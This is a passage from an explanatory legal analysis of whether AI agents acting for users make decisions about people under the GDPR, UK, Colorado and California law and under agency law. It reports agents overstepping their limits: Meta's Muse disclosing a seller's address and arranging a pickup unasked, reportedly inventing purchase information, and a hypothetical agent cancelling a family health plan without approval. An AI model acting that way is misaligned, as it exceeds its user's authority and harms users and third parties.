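# Should an AI agent acting on someone's behalf be treated as making decisions about that person?

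## AI agents and the rules for decisions about people

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps and takes actions in outside systems to reach a goal. People use agents to shop, book travel, fill out forms and write messages, and businesses use them to answer customers and handle requests. Some of these actions have lasting consequences. An agent can spend money its user needed for something else, end an insurance policy, or give a stranger someone's home address. The person harmed may be the user, who instructs the agent and for whom it acts, or someone who has never used an agent.

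Under existing rules for software that decides about people, someone who is refused a loan or loses a welfare benefit can often demand an explanation and a second look. Legislators and courts made these rules with institutions in mind, such as banks and welfare offices. They made much older rules for people who act on someone else's behalf, such as a broker who buys shares for a client. A personal AI agent picks among options that leave a person better or worse off, as a bank does, but it works on that person's instructions, as a broker does. Which set of rules applies affects whether anyone owes the person an explanation or a way to appeal.

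### What an AI agent is

Berrick (2025), in *Minding Mindful Machines*, a brief for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, dates the concept of an agent to the 1950s and notes that in its broadest sense it covers even an email auto-reply. Companies now use the name for a narrower set of products, in which the user states a task and neither the user nor the designers specify how to carry it out. In Berrick's example, a business asks an agent to project six months of sales for its main product. The agent may determine that it needs the figures for the past two years, fetch them with a retrieval tool, and consult other documents if the figures contain errors. In a typical design, the AI model picks a step, ordinary software executes it and returns the result, and the model then picks the next step.

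Software that only scores or recommends leaves the next step to a person or another program. A credit-scoring program returns a number, and a loan officer or another program then grants or refuses the loan. A comparison site ranks health plans, and the customer chooses one, signs and pays. An agent can take that next step itself, comparing the plans, selecting one and submitting the form. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) similarly contrasts earlier tools, which help a person draft an email, with agents, which can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it.

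The boundary is unclear in practice because users can keep more or less of the choice for themselves. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, distinguishes four levels of delegation. At the lowest, the agent fills a shopping cart or prepares a draft, and nothing happens until the user approves. At the second, it handles routine tasks such as renewing a subscription, within a spending cap or a list of approved services. At the third, it books, buys and sometimes signs under a delegation that outsiders can verify. At the highest, it carries out a whole chain of tasks across several services, comparing, booking, paying and forwarding the invoice. An agent at the lowest level is hard to tell from a recommendation system because the user still makes the final choice, although only from what the agent has put forward.

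An agent can have more autonomy without having more power. One definition that Berrick collected, from the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Capgemini, treats autonomy and authority as separate properties. It defines autonomy as the ability to operate and make decisions without constant human intervention, and authority as the permissions and access rights that someone has granted the agent. An agent that can plan an entire holiday but cannot pay for it has a lot of autonomy and little authority. Lawyers use "authority" in a related but stricter sense, for the power a user gives an agent to change the user's legal position, and for the limits of that power. A stored password that lets an agent into an insurance account does not by itself establish that the user empowered the agent to cancel the policy.

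### Consumer agents at the end of 2026

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026, at first for adults in the United States. Users reach it through its own app or WhatsApp. According to the company's description, carried by ABC News, a person names a goal and Muse helps turn it into a plan. The agent then works without further prompting, and can browse the web, fill in forms and negotiate for the user. It runs on a virtual machine, a software-based computer that Meta dedicates to the agent and the user's data. In December, Meta announced Muse for the European Union in *Meet Muse* (2026).

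Adoption was fast. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reported from Meta's earnings call that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent by 21 October. A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. These are Meta's own figures. According to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, from a few weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, and more than 4 million used it in some way each week. The setup and weekly counts may not describe the same week, but regular users seem to be considerably fewer than people who set up an agent.

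OpenAI introduced its equivalent, a ChatGPT feature called Dots, on 29 September. A dot keeps working between conversations, on its own computer in the cloud. The user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). At first, individuals needed a Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, and Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had no access. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month and to those European markets (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026).

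OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes dots doing household tasks. A dot catches an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. It also notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that dots can also sign in to websites with a password manager, and Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that they will soon have their own email addresses.

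US subscribers approve a dot's purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet. Purchases are easy to check this way because payment happens at a known moment. Cancelling a contract or sending a message can do as much damage, but no payment marks when either happens.

Reuters reported in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) that internal Meta posts described Muse making up information about purchases and sending users chats that seemed meant for other people. The posts record incidents and employees' worries but give no error rate, so they don't show how often a user should expect an error.

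### Three relations between an agent and the person affected

Sometimes the agent belongs to the other party, a deployer, which is a business or public body that uses an automated system in its own dealings with people. Its agent may answer a customer's complaint, price a policy or refuse a refund. Such agents were common before Muse existed. Meta's AI tools for businesses handled 10 million conversations a week by late March 2026, up from 1 million at the start of the year, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Business AI Handling 10 Million Weekly Conversations*. Vartabedian (2026) reported in *A health insurance agency’s journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent* that the US health insurance broker eHealth turned to voice agents after struggling with high call volume. The business sets the agent's aims, while the customer does not choose the agent and can only make requests of it.

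A user's agent can also affect the user. The user chose the agent and set the goal, but may not have chosen, or even seen, the step that did the harm. The agent's provider, the company that offers it, also has its own interests. Osmonbekov reported that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, so Meta would earn money from sellers while its agent helps users choose among them. A human representative in that position would have to answer for it under the duty of loyalty, which requires representatives to act in the interest of the person they represent and not in their own.

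An agent's action can also affect a third party, someone who did not instruct the agent. In Muse's first weeks, Matt Robb used it to handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace. By Robb's account, retold by Sood (2026) in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, the agent negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup. Robb learned of this only afterwards, when the buyer had already come to the building and waited. Robb lost control over who knew the address, and the buyer lost time on an appointment Robb did not know about.

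It remained unclear who was at fault. David Singleton, a Meta employee, said that the company was looking into the case and that in similar reports it had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Sood said that Muse might have overstepped its permissions, or Robb might have granted them without realising how far they went. Who was at fault made no practical difference to the buyer, who had the same wait either way.

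Robb's buyer at least took part in the exchange and could have asked questions. But an agent that moves a family's savings or gives up a shared tenancy affects third parties who exchange no messages with it and may not learn of the change for weeks.

Consumers' AI agents may soon deal routinely with those of businesses. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for doing this securely. Not every business wants to deal with consumers' agents. The insurance marketplace Insurify blocked Meta's agent, Muse, in September (Hemenway, 2026, *Online Insurance Marketplace Insurify Blocks Meta's Personal AI Agent Muse*). Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's agent improperly accessed customer accounts and disguised automated browsing as human activity. Rida noted that Perplexity disputed the claims.

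### Two bodies of rules

The first body of rules protects people who are subject to decisions. In US constitutional law, these rules include due process, the procedures a government must follow before it takes away a person's liberty, property or benefits. They also include Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which restricts some decisions that software makes about individuals without human involvement. Using software to reach decisions about individuals, with little or no human judgment, is called automated decision-making. Special rules usually apply only when the decision has a significant effect, meaning a legal or comparably serious consequence.

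The protections differ from one law to another but are broadly similar. Notice tells a person that someone has made or will make a decision about them, on what basis, and what they can do about it. Contestability gives that person a working way to challenge the outcome and obtain a review or a remedy. Some laws add human review, in which a person with the evidence, training and power to change the result reconsiders it. These protections presuppose an institution on one side and an individual on the other. The institution holds the records and controls the outcome, and the protections partly make up for that imbalance.

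Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, expects automated decision-making to increase as agents take over more complex tasks. It says organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. This position fits a bank or an insurer well, but it leaves open what follows when a private individual at home gives the instructions.

Agency law, the law of representatives, starts from the opposite situation, in which one person, the principal, asks another to act in their place. An act within the representative's authority binds the principal as if the principal had done it personally. An act beyond that authority generally does not, except in some cases where the representative appeared to be authorized. These rules let people act through others and protect those who deal with a representative in good faith. They include no general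 right to an explanation or to human review, because the principal ordinarily chooses the representative and can question or dismiss them.

An AI agent fits this scheme except that, unlike a human representative, it is not a legal person and cannot owe duties or pay damages. Rida, writing about European law, concludes that an AI agent is a means of expressing someone's will, so consent always comes from a person. On this view, the user takes the place of the principal, and claims over a faulty act are made against people and companies, including the provider.

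Procedural protections and agency law conflict over who made the decision. The protections assume that someone else decided about the affected person, while agency law treats a representative's act as the act of the person represented. That person can hardly ask for notice of a decision that was legally their own. Neither body of rules was designed for a third party who loses something when software carries out another person's wishes.

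### An invented example: Dana and Lee

In a hypothetical case, Dana pays for a family health plan that covers her and her partner, Lee. She has a personal AI agent with access to her email, bank account and insurance account. She tells it to cut household costs but does not mention insurance. The agent goes through the household's regular payments, cancels the family plan and enrols Dana in a cheaper one that covers only her and leaves her to pay a larger share of her medical bills. It does not check with her before either step. Lee, who has never used the agent and did not know about the instruction, loses cover. The insurer's own AI agent accepts the cancellation and processes the new enrolment, and no employee looks at either.

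Most parts of Dana's scenario already exist. *Almost half of Americans use AI to review health plans* (Casolo, 2026) reports that 48 percent of Americans had used an AI tool to review health insurance, based on an October 2026 survey of more than 1,000 people. The survey came from eHealth, which sells insurance, and reviewing a plan is several steps short of letting software cancel one. But Dana's request is close to the internet-bill task that OpenAI advertises, except that it involves a health plan instead of a broadband contract.

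The insurer's agent acts on Dana as a customer. Dana's agent affects Dana, who pays less each month and carries more risk. It also affects Lee, who gave no instructions. Dana's agent requested the cancellation that caused Lee's loss, and the insurer's agent carried it out. Lee might have a complaint against either side or against neither.

People disagree about what happened in such a case. Some say the agent made a decision about Dana and Lee when it chose which cost to cut, so both should have the protections that come with such decisions. Others say Dana decided to save money and the agent only carried out her decision, which makes its acts hers. A third group says no single classification fits, because the insurer's dealings with its customer, Dana's dealings with her own agent, and the agent's effect on Lee are different relations and may need different rules.

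## When the law counts an automated action as a decision about a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. In both, an institution uses software to respond to a person applying for credit or work.

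Dana and Lee had not applied to anyone when Dana's agent cancelled their family plan. Article 22 would cover the cancellation only if it was a decision made without real human involvement, it had a serious enough effect, and Dana or Lee was "subject" to it. The GDPR would also have to make somebody responsible for the cancellation, which is the hardest condition to meet for Lee.

### Whether choosing a step is a decision

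The GDPR does not define "decision". The leading interpretation is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

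The court held that calculating the score was itself a decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges relied partly on the preamble, which describes a decision as something that "may include a measure", and concluded that the word covers many kinds of act. They also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted, OQ could not get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would not owe one because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it generally does not know how the agency calculates a score. A commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the other conditions were hardly in dispute, since the preamble itself mentions credit refusals and SCHUFA's scores are produced automatically.

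Under the SCHUFA ruling, software can make a decision in the legal sense even when someone else makes the final choice. An agent that selects a health plan and submits the form does more than SCHUFA's software did, so it would be odd to treat the agent's choice as only preparation for a decision.

A better argument against applying Article 22 to Lee is that Dana's agent may have picked the family plan because it was the largest regular payment, without considering anything about Lee. The preamble describes a decision "evaluating personal aspects" of the person concerned, and the court repeated that description when it explained which risks Article 22 addresses. If evaluation is required, an action that harms Lee without assessing Lee is not a decision about Lee. But the article itself contains no such requirement. It covers automated processing "including profiling", and profiling is the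 GDPR's term for the automated evaluation of a person, so the wording implies that other processing can count too. The court did not have to settle the point, because a credit score is plainly an evaluation. Lee's case is stronger if the agent read data about Lee, such as the names on the policy or a list of past claims.

### How much human involvement is enough

Dana told the agent to cut household costs but not which cost to cut, so no person chose to cancel the family plan. Similarly, the preamble treats a refusal by a bank's software as automated, even though people write the lending policy it applies. If Dana had told the agent to cancel the family plan, she would have made the decision and the agent would only have carried it out.

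Approval requests are harder to classify. Suppose the agent had shown Dana its plan and she had tapped "approve". Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 require human involvement to be more than a token gesture, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Dana has the authority, but her competence depends on what the agent shows her. A screen that reads "Switch to cheaper health plan, save $310 a month" gives her little chance to notice that Lee will lose cover.

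Lee could use SCHUFA to argue that the decision remains automated even when Dana approves it. In that case, an agency produced a score, a bank relied on it and the result affected a woman, OQ. In the approval scenario, the agent's provider is in the agency's position, Dana in the bank's and Lee in OQ's. If Dana approves nearly everything her agent proposes, the proposal has the "determining role" that the court attributed to the score. The comparison is imperfect, since the score was about OQ while the agent's proposal is about household costs. Lee would also need evidence of how often users reject such proposals, because the finding about German banks was one of fact. The comparison doesn't help Dana when she approves a change to her own insurance, because she is both the person relying on the proposal and the person affected by it.

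### Which effects are serious enough

Ending an insurance contract has a legal effect on the policyholder. Many other actions by agents have no legal effect, and the question is then whether they affect the person in a similarly significant way. In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) published guidance for organisations that use agents to process personal data. The guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, states that automation with agents will not always involve a decision in the sense of Article 22. In its example, a company's agent follows events on the internet and sends employees summaries that match their declared interests. The agent chooses what to send, but its choices have no serious effect on anyone.

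For an effect to be significant enough, according to the AEPD, the decision must have the potential to do at least one of the following:

- significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices;
- have a prolonged or permanent impact on the person;
- in the most extreme cases, lead to exclusion or discrimination.

The tests come from the 2017 guidelines, so they were not written for agents. Lee's loss of health cover would meet the first test and, if it lasted, the second. A $300 refund request for a television would probably meet none. Smaller sums are difficult to judge without knowing the user's finances, since an unwanted $200 purchase could merely annoy some users but cause others to miss a rent payment. The tests include the word "potential", so a cancelled policy can count even if nobody falls ill before the mistake is discovered.

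The AEPD also describes a class of "other automated actions", which carry risks to people's data without falling under Article 22. Its example is an agent that can send information by email or file transfer and so might expose confidential data. An organisation must manage such risks under its general GDPR duties, and the AEPD recommends designing certain agent actions to be reversible. Muse's disclosure of the home address to Matt Robb's buyer seems to belong in this class. That disclosure probably could not be undone, so only a check before sending would help.

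The two classes differ in their effect, not in the technical means. An agent can use email to reveal an address, but also to resign from a job or end a tenancy. Software that permits all emails but requires approval for all payments would therefore miss some of the most serious decisions.

Agents create a further difficulty because an organisation may not know in advance which decisions its software will make. A bank that automates loan refusals knows what it is automating, but the AEPD points out that an agent can respond to the same input with very different sequences of actions over time. The AEPD's answer is that the organisation chooses which actions the agent may take unsupervised, but this works only for actions the organisation has thought to list.

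### Whether Dana is subject to her own agent's choice

The word "subject" was easy to apply in SCHUFA, where OQ had no say in how the agency scored her. Dana, by contrast, chose her agent, gave it access to her accounts and told it what she wanted. If its choices are legally hers, she was no more subject to a decision than someone who regrets their own purchase. Agency law supports this view, at least where the agent stayed within its authority.

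On the other hand, Article 22 contains no exception for people who chose the software. It gives people rights against automated decisions even when they have explicitly consented to them, so someone can agree to automated decision-making and still be subject to the result. The article does presuppose that another party is in charge, since it refers to human intervention "on the part of the controller", which the GDPR defines as whoever determines the purposes and means of processing personal data. If the provider is the controller of what the agent does, Dana is subject to a decision by the provider's software. If only Dana determines those purposes and means, she has no one else against whom to enforce Article 22.

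### Consent, contract and people who agreed to nothing

Article 22 is worded as a right, but the Court of Justice of the EU treats it as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the affected person objects. A controller may make a covered decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract between the controller and the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented.

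A provider of personal agents would probably rely on Dana's consent or on its contract with her. Consent under the GDPR must be specific and informed. Permission to "manage my household budget" is a weak basis for cancelling health insurance, because a person giving it is unlikely to have that in mind. The contract exception requires the automated decision to be necessary, and under the 2017 guidelines it isn't necessary if there is a less intrusive way to reach the same goal. Dana's agent could have paused and asked her. A provider can reply that people pay for agents so that they don't have to answer questions all day. That is a good reply when the decision concerns a broadband contract, but not when it concerns a family's health insurance.

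Even when a valid consent or contract permits the decision, Article 22(3) requires the controller to let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Dana could ask the provider for all three, even though she had agreed to let the agent act alone. But these rights suit her case badly, because an employee of the provider who reviewed the cancellation would know less about her needs than she does and could not restore the policy without the insurer.

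Article 22(4) sets a stricter rule for health data. It permits decisions based on them only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest laid down in law, and it requires safeguards in either case. If the agent compared plans using the family's medical bills, necessity for a contract would not be enough to justify the decision. Dana's consent would cover only her own bills, and Lee's bills may well be in the same inbox.

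An agent can also give consent itself. The AEPD describes an agent that, by mistake or because of an attack, agrees to data processing or enters into a contract on the user's behalf to access a service such as a news site. It advises organisations not to let agents consent automatically without some control. Otherwise, an agent's automated consent could authorise another automated action.

Lee has no contract with the provider and has not consented to anything. The contract exception requires a contract between the controller and "the data subject", the person whose data are processed, so Dana's subscription does not satisfy it for Lee. Unless a specific law authorised the cancellation, a controller that made a covered decision about Lee would have broken the prohibition. Article 22 therefore gives Lee stronger formal protection than Dana, but Lee can benefit from it only if there is a controller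 to enforce it against.

### Who has to comply

A business that uses an agent is fairly clearly the controller, because it decides why personal data are used and chooses the agent as a means. An AI company that runs the agent for it is usually a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf and has fewer duties. The AEPD compares this to an organisation using a travel agency. Handing a task to an agent does not reduce the organisation's obligations, and it must work out which outside services receive the data and in what role. If an AI company uses the data for its own ends, such as training its models, the AEPD treats that as a separate use that needs its own justification. Dana's insurer is therefore responsible for what its agent does, whoever built it.

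The GDPR does not apply to processing by an individual "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Under Recital 18, such activity has no connection to professional or commercial life, and could include correspondence, keeping addresses and social networking. So a person can keep a list of friends' phone numbers without writing a privacy notice.

The Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a volunteer at a Swedish church put up web pages about fellow parishioners, one of which mentioned that a colleague had injured her foot. The exemption did not apply because publishing on the internet made the information available to an indefinite number of people. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech homeowner installed a security camera after attacks on his house. The camera also recorded the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. The court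 held that surveillance directed outwards from the private setting was not purely personal, even though he only wanted to protect his family. In *Jehovan todistajat* (2018), the exemption did not cover Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland who took notes about strangers they visited while preaching door to door. The religious community could be a controller jointly with the members who preached, even without access to the notes.

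None of these rulings seems to bring Dana under the GDPR. She was managing a household's bills, and sending Lee's name to the insurer that already covered Lee is close to ordinary correspondence. After *Lindqvist*, an agent that posted Lee's medical history on a public page would fall outside the exemption. So would an agent that a landlord used to pick tenants, because letting property is a commercial activity. The exemption depends on the activity and not on the software, so it could cover one use of an agent but not another.

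The AEPD left domestic use out of its guidance, noting only that it may also raise questions of compliance.

#### The provider's position

Recital 18 adds that the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing. Lee's position therefore depends on whether the provider is a controller or a processor. If it is a processor, it must keep the data secure and meet the other duties of processors, but Article 22 requires only the controller to provide its safeguards. Dana would then be the only possible controller, and she is exempt, so Lee would have no Article 22 claim against anyone on Dana's side.

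A provider can make a reasonable case that it is only a processor. Dana sets the goal, connects her accounts and can switch the agent off. The provider does not know Lee exists until the agent opens a document with Lee's name in it, and it has no interest in whether Lee is insured. If a provider became a controller every time a user gave its agent an instruction, the makers of email programs and spreadsheets might be controllers of everything their customers wrote.

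The provider of an agent settles much more of what happens than the provider of a spreadsheet does. It selects the model, decides which steps require approval and determines what the agent remembers. Its software also turns an instruction such as "Cut my costs", which does not specify any use of Lee's data, into a particular use of that data. Some providers also have purposes of their own. A company that earns a fee from sellers when its agent completes a purchase, as Meta plans to, can hardly present itself as a neutral tool for those purchases. Social networks provide a precedent. In 2009 the EU's data protection authorities took the view that social network operators were controllers even where the users were exempt, partly because the operators decided how to use the data for advertising.

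*Jehovan todistajat* also helps Lee, because the religious community became a joint controller by organising and encouraging its members' work. But another ruling, *Fashion ID* (2019), limits how far joint control extends. A shop that placed Facebook's "Like" button on its website was a joint controller for collecting visitors' data and passing the data to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. A provider could likewise be the controller for training its models on Dana's documents without being the controller for cancelling her policy.

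The case against the provider looks strongest when the agent goes beyond its instructions, as when it acted on Dana's insurance without being asked. Under the GDPR, a processor may act only on the controller's instructions, and one that determines the purposes itself is treated as a controller for that processing. But a company whose software misreads a request has not clearly determined a purpose, so the outcome is uncertain even then.

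The insurer remains answerable either way, because it is a controller, it holds Lee's data and its agent ended Lee's cover without an employee checking. The insurer would argue that it made no decision and only carried out a policyholder's request, much as SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information. The SCHUFA ruling weakened that argument, although a credit agency chooses how to score people, while an insurer may have to accept a valid cancellation. The buyer who waited outside Matt Robb's building had no institution to turn to. A wasted trip is too slight for Article 22, but if the harm had been serious, the buyer would have had a claim only against the provider, if against anyone.

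### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would have turned Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which controllers may make them. It would also have let controllers rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision, which would have removed the objection that a personal agent could have stopped and asked. It would not have changed Lee's position, because the contract would still have had to be with the person affected.

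The change has lost support among governments. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society groups, reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* called this a step in the right direction but warned about other parts of the package. The member states agreed their common position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the next stage is trilogue, where the Council and the European Parliament negotiate a final text with the Commission. The compromise draft, which dates from March, does not bind anyone in those talks, and Article 22 applies as it stands until they produce a law.

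### The United Kingdom

Britain has already made the kind of change the Commission wanted, and gone further. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with four new articles, in force since February 2026. The old prohibition now applies mainly to decisions based on health data and other sensitive information. For other data, a controller no longer needs consent, a contract or a specific law to make significant decisions automatically, and can rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for processing.

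In return, the controller must provide safeguards for every significant decision made without "meaningful human involvement". It must inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation which effects count as significant and which cases count as meaningful involvement, so they could eventually settle whether tapping "approve" is enough.

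Under the UK rules, a third party such as Lee could no longer argue that an automated decision based on ordinary data was unlawful merely because Lee had never agreed to it. But the safeguards would apply to Lee whatever the legal basis, and no one would first have to show which exception the controller was using. If the agent relied on medical information, the stricter rule would still apply. Because the SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit, UK courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it. The UK also kept the exemption for household activity, so the provider's role is as uncertain there as in the EU.

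### Colorado

Two US states have rules that take effect on 1 January 2027, and Colorado's wording comes closer to describing what an agent does. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced an earlier AI law that never came into operation. It applies to a "consequential decision", defined as "a decision, determination, or action made about a consumer" that relates to access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits. Because the definition includes "action", there is less need to ask whether cancelling a policy was a decision. Cutting off Lee's cover also fits the statute's definition of an adverse outcome, which includes a decision that terminates a consumer's access to a service.

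The technology must "materially influence" the consequential decision. Its output must be more than a minimal factor and affect the outcome, for example by ranking or recommending options. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. This test is broader than "based solely on automated processing" because the rules still apply when a human makes the final decision.

How much broader depends on rules that the state's attorney general must adopt by the start of 2027. Under an interim draft of 6 October, the state would presume material influence when an output concerned the individual, the decision-maker had reviewed it and it was consistent with the outcome. A business could rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial information. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology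 Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the test confuses correlation with causation, because it would catch a trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds. This criticism is fair, but it concerns decisions in which a person takes part. When an agent cancels a policy alone, there is no need to presume that it influenced the outcome.

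Applying the statute to personal agents again raises the question of who must comply. The statute defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado that deploys a covered ADMT" (automated decision-making technology). Dana is not doing business by running a household. The provider is doing business, but the statute does not define "deploys", and it is unclear whether a company deploys an agent that its customer directs. The provider might instead be a developer, which must give documentation to the deployers of its product, but if the only user is a private individual, there may be no deployer to receive it.

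Providers may also try to use an exclusion for technology that communicates in natural language. It covers software that informs, recommends, answers questions or generates other content, as long as no one markets, configures or intends the software for consequential decisions and a usage policy prohibits using its content for them. A chatbot that explains health plans could meet these conditions. An agent that submits the cancellation goes beyond the listed functions, and a provider that advertises help with insurance would also fail the marketing condition.

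The statute covers insurance, but most of it does not apply to Dana's insurer. It treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are already subject to a Colorado law against unfair discrimination by algorithms. Except in employment matters, its main provisions also do not apply to health insurers, because they are "covered entities" under HIPAA, the federal law on health information. Their main remaining duty is to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. A Colorado resident who lost health coverage through an insurer's AI agent would therefore have less protection under this law than someone refused a loan by a bank's software.

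It is also uncertain when the statute will be enforced. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay enforcement. xAI sued over the earlier law in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge then shielded alleged violations from investigation and penalties until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The pause extends to a replacement law such as SB 26-189, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to file the request, the National Law Review reported. The duties could therefore begin on 1 January, some weeks or months before they can be enforced. Only the attorney general can enforce them,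 and the statute gives Dana and Lee no right to sue.

### California

California's regulations on automated decision-making are part of the state's consumer privacy law and apply only to businesses that meet at least one of three thresholds. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, lists these as about $28 million in annual revenue, the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information. The regulations would therefore cover the large AI companies but not Dana.

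The technology must "substantially replace" human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules do not apply to a business that has such a reviewer, although Colorado's rules still could.

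The definition of a significant decision excludes personal agents because, as Zweifel-Keegan explains, it is limited to the "provision or denial" of services in the covered fields. A lender can provide or deny a loan, but the company behind Dana's agent neither provides nor denies loans, homes or medical treatment. It only affects what Dana asks others for. Colorado's definition, which refers to a consumer's access, could more easily cover software acting for the applicant.

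California's list also omits insurance. It includes health care, but paying for treatment may not count as providing it, and the state's privacy law largely exempts medical information that HIPAA already protects. The California rules are therefore unlikely to apply to a conventional insurer like Dana's. A company that both insures its members and runs the hospitals they use would be a harder case.

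The table shows how the four laws would apply to the case of Dana and Lee if it had happened in each place. The first two columns of results concern Dana's agent, and the last concerns the insurer's.

| Law | Dana | Lee | The insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU: Article 22 GDPR** | Covered if the provider is a controller. Her explicit consent can permit the decision, but she may still ask for human intervention and contest it. | Dana is exempt. Lee has a claim against the provider only if it is a controller and the cancellation is a decision about Lee. No exception would then apply. | Must comply as controller. The contract exception fits Dana. It fits Lee only if Lee is a party to the policy. |
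| **UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025** | Safeguards apply if the provider is a controller. Decisions based on health data face stricter conditions. | Same safeguards as Dana, and the same doubt about the provider. Lee's consent matters mainly if the agent used health data. | May automate decisions based on ordinary data, but must inform both people and let them contest the result. |
| **Colorado: SB 26-189** | Covered only if the provider "deploys" the agent. | Losing cover is an adverse outcome, but Dana is not a deployer and the provider may not be one. | Largely exempt as a health insurer. |
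| **California: privacy regulations** | Not covered, because the provider neither provides nor denies a listed service. | Not covered, for the same reason. | Probably not covered, because insurance is not a listed field. |

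## When an agent's act counts as the user's own

Rules on automated decisions apply only when an organisation is responsible for the decision, and on Dana's side of the case there may be none. Agency law offers an argument for accepting that result. If a traveller sends an assistant to buy a train ticket, the traveller has bought a ticket, and nobody would say the assistant made a decision about the traveller. By the same reasoning, Dana cancelled her own insurance using software, so nobody owes her notice or an explanation.

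The argument works only if the agent's act counts as Dana's. Under agency law, a representative's act binds the principal if the principal authorised it, made it look authorised to the other side, or accepted it afterwards. The US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz notes that a court might consider each of these conditions when a consumer's AI agent buys a product.

### Authority, apparent authority and ratification

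Actual authority is the power that the principal has given the representative, in words or by implication. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, illustrate it with a representative told to send a document by overnight mail. The instruction names no courier, but the representative may choose one because the law implies whatever authority the representative reasonably understands to be necessary for the task. Suppose the principal allows up to $100 and wants delivery by 10 a.m. A representative who picks a $95 courier over a $75 postal service has probably stayed within that authority if the post has been unreliable. One who spends $150 has exceeded it and may have to pay the extra $50.

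Apparent authority protects whoever the representative deals with (the counterparty). It arises when the principal's own conduct leads the counterparty to reasonably believe that the representative has authority. A representative cannot create it just by claiming to be authorised. In Riedl and Desai's example, an employee has the title of VP of Operations and a matching business card and email signature. A supplier may rely on these when signing a large contract, even if the company never gave the employee power to sign it. The company bears the risk because it controls what outsiders see.

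Users of AI agents create such appearances easily. Dana connected her insurance account, and the insurer received a cancellation from someone logged in as her. The insurer might not have known that software was involved, in which case it would say that it dealt with Dana herself. But a login does not prove authority. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical protocols cannot establish under what legal authority an agent acted or whether anyone validly granted it.

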